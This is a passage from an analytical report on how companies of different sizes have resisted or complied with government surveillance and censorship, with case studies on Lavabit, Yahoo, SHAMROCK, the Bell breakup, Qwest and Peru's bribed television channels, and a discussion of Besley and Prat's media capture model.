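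Levison offered to collect the target's data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the order's 60 days, or daily for another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what he supplied. On 16 July it obtained a warrant for the keys, and on 1 August a district judge ordered Levison to surrender them by the following afternoon. He gave the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On 5 August the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison handed over the keys and then closed the company.

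Lavabit appealed, and the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed briefs in support. Lavabit argued that the pen/trap law didn't allow a court to demand encryption keys. In April 2014 the Fourth Circuit upheld the sanctions without deciding that question, because Lavabit had never made the argument in the district court. Levison's only objection to surrendering the keys under the pen/trap order had been a single sentence about the security of his network. An appeals court can sometimes consider a new argument if the trial court made a plain error, but Lavabit hadn't claimed that it did.

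A company with a legal department would very likely have avoided this mistake. Levison appeared at the first hearing without a lawyer, and the judges remarked that he probably shouldn't have been allowed to, since companies, unlike individuals, generally can't represent themselves in federal court. In *Secrets, Lies and Snowden's Email* (Transcend Media Service, 2014), he blames the speed and secrecy of the case. He says he needed a week to find a suitable lawyer, who then couldn't reach the Virginia court in time. He explained the case to about a dozen other lawyers but couldn't tell anyone else that he needed one. The judges found that he had ignored the FBI's repeated requests to talk, but he says he was in contact with its agents every other day.

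Levison's main obstacle seems to have been time rather than money. The Fourth Circuit noted that he had never given a lack of funds as his reason for appearing alone. He needed expert lawyers within days, and the donated help came too late to raise the arguments that mattered. Merrill had time to find the ACLU because nobody was fining him.

### Closing instead of complying

Levison had already surrendered the keys when he closed Lavabit, so the closure didn't defeat the court's order. It did leave the government no future messages to decrypt, though the keys might still have unlocked older traffic if anyone had recorded it. The Fourth Circuit also noted that investigators had lost six weeks of data about their target during the dispute.

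Customers got this protection only by losing the service. According to EFF, some also lost emails they had stored nowhere else. In *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down*, security expert Schneier (2013) applauded the decision but pointed out that Levison could make it only because he didn't answer to shareholders. If the heads of Facebook or Google tried to close their companies rather than answer national security letters, Schneier wrote, "They would be fired." The freedom to shut down is an advantage for small companies, though it comes from private ownership as much as from size.

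Schneier also saw that the closures would leave customers with fewer alternatives to the large providers. Silent Circle, another company selling secure communications, shut its email service the same week because it expected a government demand, though it had not received one. If small companies regularly refuse by closing, the state ends up dealing with a more concentrated industry.

Closing also works only against some demands. It can frustrate a government that wants a company to keep supplying something, such as access to messages. But if a government wants a service to disappear, as American officials did with ICEBlock, closing gives it what it wants.

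### Yahoo in the surveillance court

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order companies, without a warrant for each person, to help with surveillance of people whom the government reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo received directives under the act on 8 November 2007 and refused the same day.

The *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2008), by a senior Justice Department lawyer, includes Yahoo's letter of refusal as an attachment. Yahoo argued that the directives might violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches because they could sweep in Americans who were abroad or who wrote to people abroad. The multibillion-dollar company also argued that Congress couldn't weaken the courts' constitutional role, citing the 2007 ruling that Merrill's small internet provider had won with donated lawyers.

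The letter also shows a less idealistic motive. Customers were suing telephone companies for their alleged part in earlier warrantless surveillance, and Yahoo feared that the new law's promise of immunity would expire before the directives did. A court order would protect it. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Yahoo kept resisting after it got one.

The government took the dispute to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. On 25 April 2008 the court found the directives lawful and told Yahoo to comply. Four days later, Yahoo's outside lawyer could read a redacted copy of the 98-page opinion, but he couldn't take notes on a page that affected what Yahoo would have to do. He received his own copy on 5 May, the day the government wanted to know whether Yahoo would obey. Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* reports that the government also filed documents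 that Yahoo never saw.

Yahoo appealed and asked to delay compliance during the appeal. In response, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008) proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if Yahoo lost its request for a delay and still refused to comply. At that minimum, the total after *n* weeks would have been $1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1), or $26 million after four weeks, $446 million after eight and about $7.2 billion after twelve, which was Yahoo's revenue for the whole year, according to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald. Lavabit's fine would have reached $420,000 in twelve weeks. Because a court can set a penalty to suit the company, a large income doesn't let a company hold out much longer.

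The court denied the delay on 9 May, and Yahoo began complying on 12 May, according to its report to the court (Yahoo, 2008). Yahoo never had to pay the fine. It lost its appeal in August. The judges accepted that Yahoo could assert its customers' constitutional rights, but held that the government needed no traditional warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence and that its safeguards were adequate, according to a summary by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014). Nobody took the case to the Supreme Court.

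Yahoo did almost everything that Lavabit failed to do. It had specialist lawyers with security clearances, raised its constitutional arguments at the start, and got a decision on them. But it lost, whereas Lavabit's botched appeal at least left the legal question open. With the court's permission, the government showed documents from Yahoo's case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. WFAE's *U.S. Threatened To Fine Yahoo $250K A Day* (2014) relays a Washington Post account that Yahoo's defeat helped bring Google, Facebook, Apple and AOL into the Prism surveillance programme.

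Each email provider held its own customers' messages, so the government couldn't get Yahoo's data from Google, and every refusal left a gap in its coverage. But having more providers might not have helped much, because a defeat for the first company to fight made it harder for the next to justify the expense.

Secrecy also kept Yahoo from using its public standing, which had served Apple so well. Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users and couldn't tell them about the case. It wasn't publicly linked to the case until June 2013, when it was named in a New York Times report, reprinted in The Tech as *Secret-court ruling in 2008 put tech firms in legal data bind* (2013). The government had marked its request to fine Yahoo to stay classified until 2033. Merrill had the same problem on a smaller scale. He wrote anonymously in 2007 that he would have lobbied Congress during its debate on the Patriot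 Act if he had been free to speak. Levison couldn't give his reasons when he announced that he was closing his service, but many customers guessed them.

### How often companies of each size refuse

Merrill's case disproves the claim that only giants can refuse. But three cases can't show how often companies refuse, and we know about these three because somebody fought. A small company that received a national security letter, sent the records and obeyed the gag would have left no public trace.

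The available totals suggest that court challenges are very rare. Besides Merrill, The Tech lists Google, Twitter, some smaller communications providers and a group of librarians among those that contested parts of national security letters. Even a hundred challenges to the letters of 2003 to 2005 would be fewer than one per thousand letters. Many of those letters sought banking or credit records, so the figure is weak evidence about internet companies in particular.

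Data on ordinary law enforcement requests is better but comes mostly from giants. *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* counts 125,877 American demands to Meta and 107,306 to Google in 2022. Similar compliance rates at Google, Facebook and Twitter in 2017 suggest that size makes little difference among large companies, but none of the three was nearly as small as Calyx. There seems to be no published comparison of how often small and large companies refuse. Even a good comparison of refusals would miss some resistance. Lawyers who handle national security requests told the New York Times that companies rarely go to court but often negotiate in private to narrow what they hand over.

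## American telegraph and telephone companies before and after the Bell breakup

American telecommunications comes closer than any other industry to a direct test of the two arguments. For most of the twentieth century, one company, AT&T, ran most of the country's telephone network. An antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984, and by the end of 2006 mergers had put much of it back together. Throughout this period the government wanted access to people's messages and calls, but its largest early success was with telegrams, which it had to get from three companies.

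### How the Army recruited three telegraph companies

During the Second World War, military censors read international telegrams under wartime law and passed copies of foreign messages to military intelligence. In August 1945 the Army wanted to keep receiving the copies in peacetime, so it set up Project SHAMROCK. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran the project from the agency's creation in 1952 until the project ended in May 1975.

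Most of what the public knows about SHAMROCK comes from the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976) describes how two Army representatives visited the companies that carried most of the traffic, in New York on 18 August 1945. They tried ITT first, and an official there "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union then agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. On 21 August the Army representatives returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company wouldn't want to be the only one not cooperating. ITT's president gave in, on condition that the attorney general found the programme legal. RCA's president was willing to cooperate on similar terms.

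ITT's final refusal lasted three days at most. The Army used Western Union's consent to put pressure on ITT, so having a competitor made ITT easier to persuade. Three companies give the public three chances of a refusal only if they decide independently.

The Communications Act of 1934 forbade carriers to disclose the messages they handled, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Executives also worried that their employees' union, which had reported minor breaches of the rules before, might expose a major one. Even so, they were apparently willing to ignore their lawyers if Attorney General Tom Clark would protect them. The Church Committee found no proof that Clark promised this in 1945, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

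The companies asked for protection again in 1947. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, assured ITT and RCA that they wouldn't face prosecution, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to get Congress to legalise the programme. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in a closed session, but because the vote wasn't unanimous and the Defense Department didn't want a floor debate, the amendment went no further. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and as far as investigators could discover, no company asked again in the programme's remaining 26 years.

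### What each company handed over

RCA and ITT gave the government virtually all their international telegrams. Western Union gave only the messages of certain foreign targets and, later, everything sent to one country. From the start, Western Union wanted its own staff to run the microfilm camera and handle the messages. RCA didn't want its employees involved, so it gave the Army office space and let soldiers in civilian clothes do the sorting.

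This difference mattered more once the technology changed. While telegrams arrived on paper tape and microfilm, there were probably too many to search by content. In the early 1960s RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search it electronically. ITT made the same change around 1965. The agency could pick out telegrams by or about Americans on its "watch lists", which came to include people active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. Western Union never used magnetic tape. In the 1960s its managers discovered the government's microfilm machine in their transmission room and asked whose it was. The company stopped the copying in 1972.

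In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month without warrants. The Church Committee thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme that had ever affected Americans. Western Union's customers had somewhat more privacy than RCA's, which is a benefit of having more than one company. But customers could not choose Western Union for that reason, because they didn't know the programme existed.

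The government doesn't seem to have threatened or rewarded anyone. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Britt Snider recalls questioning company witnesses as a lawyer for the committee. They all told him their companies had received no money or favours and had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence. A retired RCA executive said the Army had asked for help and that this was enough for him. No company could find a written agreement. Very few people at each company knew about the arrangement, and later managers assumed it was valid because it already existed. The companies had wanted the state to protect them from prosecution for doing what it asked.

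The committee named the companies involved in SHAMROCK, although President Gerald Ford and his attorney general had asked it not to publish its findings on the programme. Louis Tordella, who had overseen SHAMROCK at the NSA, had told Snider that exposing the companies could bring lawsuits and would discourage others from cooperating for years.

### Wiretapping when AT&T ran the network

Telephones were simpler because the government had one main company to deal with. AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, set the standards for the American network and built or approved its equipment. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress, describes wiretapping in those days as attaching a listening device to the circuit for a particular telephone number. This was cheap, and the network worked the same way nationwide.

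When a technical problem did come up, the police and the local monopoly settled it between themselves. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) notes that such deals had the disadvantage of escaping public knowledge and legislative oversight.

Telephone companies sometimes refused to help investigators in this period. Soon after Congress passed a wiretapping law in 1968, a local company refused to help the FBI with a tap that a court had authorised. In 1970 a federal appeals court agreed that the law didn't oblige the company to help, and Congress amended the law two months later. New York Telephone, a Bell subsidiary, lost a similar dispute at the Supreme Court in 1977, in a case that the Justice Department later cited against Apple. Both companies were contesting how far a court could make them help. There is less sign that companies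 resisted taps that no court had approved. By 1976 AT&T held records of the lines that the FBI had tapped without warrants, and when a House subcommittee subpoenaed the records, the Ford administration tried to stop AT&T from handing them over.

The military liked dealing with one integrated company. In 1981 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T because national defense depended on the company's network, but the department went ahead with the case.

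### More companies and digital technology

The settlement took effect in January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses and gave up its local telephone companies, which were grouped into seven independent regional companies. The separation was mostly vertical. Long-distance service and equipment became competitive markets, but most households still had only one choice for local telephone service. To tap a home telephone, the FBI needed the help of one local company, as it had before.

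The number of companies that mattered to the police still grew, as mobile operators and other new carriers entered the market. EPIC's *FBI Report on Wiretap Capacity 2/96* (1996) includes a statement that the FBI had collected information from over a thousand carriers to estimate how many wiretaps it would need. In *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994*, Neel (1997) testified for 1,100 local telephone companies. These totals exaggerate the effect of the breakup, because many small independent companies had existed alongside the Bell System for decades.

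By the early 1990s the FBI was complaining that it could no longer carry out some court-approved wiretaps. The House Judiciary Committee blamed both the Bell breakup and the spread of new technology. Their effects are hard to separate because the two happened at the same time, but some evidence helps.

The network began going digital before the breakup. In September 1984, eight months after it, an AT&T manager told senators that parts of the network had been turning voices into ones and zeros since the 1960s and that the rest was rapidly following (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight on Communications Privacy*, 1985). Nearly half of the major telephone companies' switches were digital in 1989, and by 1993, 80% were. An undivided AT&T would very likely have gone digital too, though perhaps more slowly. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the breakup and deregulation with speeding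 up innovation.

The FBI's own examples were mostly technical. In April 1994 it gave Congress a list of 183 cases in which federal, state or local agencies had run into trouble:

| Problem | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Mobile network could handle too few taps at once | 54 |
| Dialled digits not captured together with the sound | 33 |
| Speed dialling, voice dialling or call waiting | 20 |
| Voicemail | 12 |
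| Call forwarding | 10 |
| Target's calls not separable from other customers' on business lines | 8 |
| Mobile company unable to intercept long-distance calls | 4 |
| Other | 42 |

Only the four long-distance cases look as though they might result from different companies owning different parts of the network. The list has no category for companies that refused to help. But the FBI was trying to prove that technology was blocking its wiretaps, so it had no reason to record how much time it spent dealing with more companies.

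The Office of Technology Assessment thought the industry's engineers were quite capable of making the new networks tappable, and that any serious trouble from then on would probably come from dealing with so many diverse and entrepreneurial firms. It also found that no company would spend its own money on making its network tappable unless the law bound its competitors as well. When AT&T was a monopoly, it could have designed a solution once, installed it everywhere and passed the cost on to its customers.

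The most plausible explanation is that digital technology and mobile telephones made the old method of wiretapping ineffective, and competition then kept the companies from quietly building a new one, so the government had to go to Congress.

### A law to restore access

The result was the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). Earlier laws required telephone companies to help with wiretaps as best they could, but CALEA requires them to design their networks so that wiretaps are possible. A carrier must be able to isolate a target's calls, identify the numbers at both ends, and send all this to police at another location, without the target noticing. Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to existing equipment. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment comply, but the government would pay for extra capacity.

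The Justice Department got less than it had asked for. Earlier proposals covered every provider of electronic communications, which according to the House Judiciary Committee meant every business and institution in the country. Original versions would also have banned any new service that the police couldn't tap. The final law applied only to telephone carriers. It exempted private networks and information services such as email and internet access, and Apple later cited this exemption against the FBI. Police may not dictate how a company designs its network, and they can't switch on a tap at a carrier's premises without one of its employees. Customers may encrypt their calls, and a carrier must decrypt them only if it supplied the encryption and has the key.

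Fragmentation probably contributed to these limits. The industry had long solved problems with the police company by company, but the House Judiciary Committee thought this was becoming unworkable as companies and services multiplied. That forced the government to argue its case in public, and civil liberties groups joined the negotiations. Forrestal had faced the same choice in 1948 and dropped his amendment because three companies were willing to continue without one. Still, a powerful monopoly could have lobbied for many of the same concessions, and new technology would eventually have raised the question of network design no matter who owned the networks.

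### Ten years of slow compliance

The law originally gave carriers until October 1998 to comply. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) found that the FBI had spent more than $450 million and that, by the FBI's estimate, only 10 to 20% of landline switches complied. About half of pre-1995 mobile switches complied, as did about 90% of newer ones. The auditors couldn't vouch for the compliance figures because carriers didn't have to report their progress.

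The delay arose partly because Congress had let the industry write the technical standards. The FBI thought the standards left out capabilities it needed, and years of litigation followed. Carriers also asked the Federal Communications Commission for extensions, and it granted hundreds. A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for disobeying an order to comply, but the FBI had never asked for such an order. The FBI told the auditors that it had no grounds to, since older equipment counted as compliant until the government paid to upgrade it, and extensions covered newer equipment.

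Most of the $450 million had gone on software, which each carrier then had to activate. The FBI estimated that agreements with four carriers would bring about 90% of landline switches into compliance, so the small companies weren't the main obstacle at this stage. It reached terms with two of the four for a total of $4.5 million. Another asked for $170 million when the FBI had only about $45 million left, and the talks stopped. The large companies had a great deal of bargaining power, but they used it to argue about money and didn't object to wiretaps in principle.

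Landline customers gained little protection from the delay. Police could still tap most landlines in the traditional way, and by 2004, 88% of court-authorised wiretaps were for portable devices such as mobile phones. When the auditors asked the FBI for examples of failed intercepts, none of the 23 it supplied involved a landline. Where CALEA equipment worked, it made wiretapping easier, because a carrier could set up a tap from a central office. Previously, its staff and the police both had to go to the switch. In August 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband providers and to many companies that carried telephone calls over the internet.

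### Qwest's refusal after 2001

CALEA covered wiretaps approved by a court or another lawful authority. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to conduct surveillance without court orders, and the agency again needed the companies' help. By then mergers had reduced the seven regional telephone companies to four: Verizon, SBC, BellSouth and Qwest. AT&T remained a separate long-distance company until SBC bought it in 2005 and took its name.

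The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. Early the next year Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward with company documents about equipment in an AT&T building in San Francisco that copied internet traffic and sent it to a locked room. According to Klein, only people with NSA clearance could enter the room. The Electronic Frontier Foundation used his evidence in a lawsuit against AT&T.

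In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA records of their customers' domestic calls, and that Qwest had refused. BellSouth and Verizon disputed the report, and the newspaper later said it couldn't confirm that either had contracted with the agency to supply the records. Qwest's refusal is better established. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive until 2002, said Nacchio had turned the request down because the government had no warrant or other legal authority for it and showed no wish to get one.

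According to USA Today's sources, NSA officials told Qwest that it was the only large company holding out, much as the Army had told ITT in 1945. The officials also hinted that Qwest might lose classified government work if it refused. Qwest suggested that the agency ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for approval or get a letter from the attorney general's office, but the agency declined both. Nacchio's successor ended the talks in 2004.

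Qwest defied the government even though it was the smallest of the four regional companies and was in financial trouble. It provided local telephone service in 14 western states, and its refusal kept its own records out of the NSA's database. But when a Qwest customer called someone in New York or Texas, another carrier might well have a record of the call.

### Whether the government punished Qwest

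Nacchio has claimed that the NSA retaliated against Qwest for his refusal to cooperate. In April 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling Qwest shares in 2001 while knowing the company was likely to miss its financial targets. In court papers that became public that October, he said he had been optimistic about Qwest because he expected large secret government contracts, and that the NSA withdrew an opportunity worth hundreds of millions of dollars after he refused a request he thought illegal. The jury never heard this defence. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2009, and he went to prison.

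The suggestion that the government prosecuted Nacchio in revenge is weak because prosecutors had ordinary evidence against him, and other Qwest executives faced charges over the company's finances. The claim about lost contracts is more plausible, since USA Today had separately reported the NSA's hint about classified work. But that claim comes mainly from Nacchio, who as a defendant had an obvious motive to make it, and the relevant documents are still largely secret. He also dated the meeting to February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, so the request he describes may not be the one USA Today reported. If the claim is true, even a company with millions of private customers can depend on the state enough for a lost contract to hurt it.

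### Congress grants immunity

Members of Congress tried to find out what the companies had done. RCR Wireless reported that two senators wrote to the heads of AT&T, Sprint Nextel and Verizon in February 2006 with detailed questions about the eavesdropping. In October 2007 a House committee was investigating Qwest and the parent companies of the two largest mobile operators, according to RCR Wireless' *Markey wants telecom carriers to speak up on wiretapping details* (2007). The committee's chairman, John Dingell, wanted to know whether the programme had broken the law, but he also spoke of the companies' "difficult position", RCR Wireless reported.

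Customers had filed dozens of lawsuits by July 2008, when Congress passed the law that gave the companies retroactive immunity. A court had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the government had told the company in writing that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but didn't have to decide whether the surveillance had been legal. A federal judge dismissed the main group of lawsuits in June 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

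The immunity Congress granted in 2008 was the kind of protection the telegraph companies had wanted in the 1940s. Forrestal could promise it only for as long as the Truman administration lasted, whereas Congress could make it permanent and retroactive. Qwest's refusal should have given it an advantage over AT&T, which faced potentially enormous damages. The law removed that liability, so a company that receives a similar request in future has less reason to refuse.

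### How much the breakup mattered

Without the breakup, Qwest's refusal would probably not have happened. Its local business had been part of the Bell System until 1984, and AT&T, which ran that system, is the company whose cooperation after 2001 is best documented. A single national company would have made a single decision, and the evidence from SHAMROCK and AT&T suggests it would have cooperated.

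But separate ownership made Qwest's refusal possible without ensuring it. ITT was also independent, and it gave in within days. Both companies asked for much the same assurance from the attorney general. ITT apparently received something it could accept, while the NSA wouldn't get an assurance for Qwest. If the agency had produced a letter, Qwest might have cooperated as the other companies did.

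The government also wanted as many records as it could get but didn't need them all, so it benefited from each company that complied. Qwest could withhold its own records but couldn't stop the programme. If the programme had needed records from all four regional companies, Qwest's refusal would have stopped it.

The separation didn't last either. AT&T bought BellSouth in December 2006, seven months after USA Today's report. The Justice Department had approved the purchase without conditions, and there is no public evidence that AT&T's help with surveillance influenced that decision. AT&T now owned the long-distance business and four of the seven regional companies that the settlement had created. Verizon owned two, and Qwest owned one.

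## Peru's television channels and the cost of buying a whole industry

Qwest's refusal couldn't stop the NSA's programme, because the government could manage without one company's records. But a government that wants to keep a scandal off television needs every channel to cooperate, because any one of them can broadcast the story. In Peru in the late 1990s, an intelligence chief tried to buy the silence of the whole television industry, and he kept detailed records of what he paid.

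### What Vladimiro Montesinos paid

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990. He put Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army officer and former lawyer for drug dealers, in charge of the national intelligence service. Peru still held elections and had courts, an opposition and private media, but Montesinos bribed people in all three. He made them sign receipts and sometimes contracts, and he filmed many of the meetings. The films incriminated the people he had paid. They could also have brought down Fujimori, who therefore couldn't dismiss Montesinos.

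*How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), by the economists McMillan and Zoido, uses these records to compare prices from 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term.

| Whom Montesinos bribed | How many he needed | Usual bribe per month | Total per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition members of Congress | 10 of 69 | $5,000–$20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court, and some in lower courts | $5,000–$10,000 | About $250,000 |
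| Television owners | All the widely watched channels | $500,000 or more at the main channels | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because many of their receipts are missing, but the gap between television and everything else is far too large for that to explain. A typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a typical politician. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million a month, five times what Montesinos paid all the opposition politicians together.

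Montesinos paid Channel 2's owners $500,000 a month under a contract that let him review each day's news before it aired. The owners also promised to broadcast nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval. No court was likely to enforce such a contract, so he paid in monthly instalments. For each one, the channel gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he destroyed once the channel had done its part. He told associates that he met the television owners at 12:30 every day to plan the evening news.

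Montesinos also had cheaper ways to reward the channels. The state increased its advertising by 52% between 1997 and 1999 and became the country's biggest advertiser. It let media companies pay off tax debts by running free advertisements for a government health agency. Montesinos persuaded a bank to refinance about $13 million that Channels 2 and 4 owed, and he used his influence over the courts to help Channel 5 with a lawsuit. Channel 13's owner dismissed a popular commentator in exchange for business help and judicial favours. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) distinguishes capture from older methods, such as banning a newspaper, by the same mixture of ownership, financial dependence and legal pressure.

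### Why television cost so much more

One explanation is that television owners were rich, so a few thousand dollars a month wouldn't have interested them. But their companies were also heavily in debt, which is reportedly why they were willing to sell. McMillan and Zoido think wealth is only part of the explanation, and that the owners also had a much stronger bargaining position.

In 2000 Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, 10 short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to join it, and 5 more to stay in their own parties and inform for him. That left 52 opposition members he didn't need. If one politician asked for too much, Montesinos could try another, and because he had bought two more votes than he needed, no single member could threaten to take the majority away. He had similar leverage over judges. He needed only three of the five on the Supreme Court,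 and in the lower courts he could often steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge.

Montesinos had no such choice with television. However many channels he had bought, one more that reported freely could still do him serious harm. McMillan and Zoido call this "holdup power", and it let each owner demand a good share of what silence was worth to Montesinos. Silencing television was therefore an all-must-comply demand, unlike winning a vote in Congress.

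Television also mattered more to Montesinos than the other institutions. People rarely join a protest unless they expect many others to join, and a broadcast tells everyone about a scandal and lets them know that everyone else has heard. He cared much less about serious newspapers. He complained to an associate that *El Comercio* printed only 80,000 copies, whereas Channel 4 reached two million people. He did pay the tabloids that most Peruvians read, including one that received $3,000 to $4,000 per front-page headline.

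McMillan and Zoido conclude from the prices that television was the strongest check on the government. The ranking is persuasive, but the hundredfold difference in price is a poor measure of how much stronger television was, because an owner's price also depended on their wealth and bargaining power.

### What happened to an owner who refused

Baruch Ivcher, a naturalised Peruvian of Israeli origin, owned most of Channel 2. In 1997 the channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos earned far more than his government salary. Ivcher later said he had turned down an offer of $19 million to give the government a veto over the channel's news.

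The Interior Ministry took away one channel owner's citizenship, and Peruvian law barred foreigners from owning television channels. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders, who later signed a $500,000-a-month contract. A state that controls the courts can therefore replace an owner it can't bribe.

Montesinos did this only once, probably because of the political backlash. Demonstrators filled the streets of Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned Peru, and Fujimori withdrew the country from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it held a hearing on the case. McMillan and Zoido think the backlash gave the other owners bargaining power, because they knew the government would rather pay them than face another one. But the owners had also seen what Ivcher lost, and might otherwise have asked for more.

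### The channel Montesinos left alone

Channel N was a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, because most Peruvians couldn't afford the monthly fee. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially healthy newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. Montesinos may have thought the channel was harmless, or realised that its owners valued their reputation too highly to sell.

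On 14 September 2000, two opposition congressmen played a tape at a press conference that Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken from his office. It showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition member of Congress, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos ordered the channels he had bought to play the story down. Channel N broadcast the tape repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. The other channels then began showing it too, perhaps because so many viewers already knew about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

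A single holdout with a very small audience had defeated a scheme that cost more than $3 million a month, though other factors helped. The economy had been weak for two years, and Fujimori's blatantly rigged re-election had already brought protesters onto the streets. Film of a man counting out banknotes is also much harder to deny than a newspaper report. In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released recordings that incriminated President Leonid Kuchma. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office.

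Channel N doesn't clearly support either the argument for giants or the argument against them. It was tiny, but it was backed by a larger company with sound finances and a reputation to protect. That company's main business was news, so the government had fewer other favours to offer it.

### Besley and Prat's model

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, built a model of this kind of bribery. A politician in office wants to be re-elected. Voters would remove a bad politician, but they can't tell a bad one from a good one without proof. Sometimes the media obtain proof that the politician is bad. They can publish it or suppress it, but they can't invent it. The outcome depends on four quantities:

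- *n* is the number of media outlets, all of which have the proof.
- *r* is what re-election is worth to the politician.
- *a* is the total audience revenue that the story can bring in, from sales or advertising. The outlets that publish it share this equally, so if three publish, each gets *a*/3.
- *τ* (tau) is the transaction cost. The politician has to spend *τ* to give an outlet a benefit worth 1. It is high where laws and prosecutors make such payments difficult.

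The politician can offer each outlet a payment to stay silent. If even one outlet publishes, every voter learns the truth and the politician loses the election, so paying only some outlets would waste money. The politician therefore makes offers only if every outlet will accept.

Each outlet can work this out too. It knows that the others are about to stay silent, so if it refuses, it will have the story to itself and earn the whole of *a*. It won't accept anything worth less than that, and a benefit worth *a* costs the politician *τa*. Every other outlet is in the same position. The politician must therefore pay each of them as if it were a monopolist, at a total cost of *nτa*. Capture happens only if

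*nτa* ≤ *r*.

Suppose re-election is worth 100 to a politician, the story would earn 10, and transaction costs double any payment. Silencing one outlet then costs 20. Silencing four costs 80, so the politician pays and is 20 better off. Silencing six would cost 120, more than re-election is worth, so the politician pays nobody and the story comes out.

If all six outlets publish, each earns only 10/6, or about 1.7, but none would have stayed silent for less than 10. Adding outlets always makes capture harder in this model because competition reduces what an outlet earns from publishing without reducing what it charges for silence.

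More outlets also make capture harder in a version of the model where the government can reward friendly outlets only with interviews, not cash. An interview is worth less to an outlet when all its rivals have one too, but the value of being the only outlet to break a scandal stays the same.

However, a government may have to pay far fewer outlets than the market contains. When Besley and Prat let outlets in their model choose how much to spend on reporting, the government had to pay only those good enough to uncover the story. A country could have hundreds of newspapers, of which a corrupt politician would need to pay only three.

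### Owners with other businesses

The transaction cost depends heavily on who owns the outlet. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state media, unless they have protections like the BBC's, and highest for private companies with many shareholders. They also expect it to be lower for an outlet that belongs to a larger group than for an independent one, because the government can reward the owner through a policy that helps the group's other businesses.

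Their example is FIAT, the Italian carmaker, whose group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003. FIAT stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports, subsidies for new-car buyers, and heavy spending on roads, and Italy had all three at various times after the war. Observers generally regarded the two newspapers as friendly to whichever party was in power. This evidence is only suggestive, because Italian governments had other reasons to help such a large employer.

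Conglomerate ownership can outweigh the protection gained by adding outlets. If the six outlets in the example belonged to conglomerates and the transaction cost fell from 2 to 1.5, silencing them all would cost 90 instead of 120, and the government would buy them. Separating the outlets from their owners' other businesses could restore the protection without adding competitors. This supports vertical separation, as distinct from horizontal fragmentation, when a state wants to silence everyone.

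### Evidence from other countries

Besley and Prat compared 88 countries to see whether their model roughly fit the facts. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the president or prime minister had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher in the concentrated markets, at 3.5 compared with 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6.

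They call this evidence crude and warn against reading it as cause and effect. A ruler in power for decades has had time to close newspapers or hand them to friends, so a long reign could produce a concentrated press. The evidence has improved only slowly since then. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) still describes systematic evidence on how ownership affects content across many outlets and countries as "surprisingly limited".

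Counting outlets can also be misleading, because one owner may decide for several outlets and some outlets matter much more than others. In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat therefore grouped outlets by owner and measured each owner's share of people's attention to news. Using a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries, they found that the leading media organisation in the average country had a share of about 12%.

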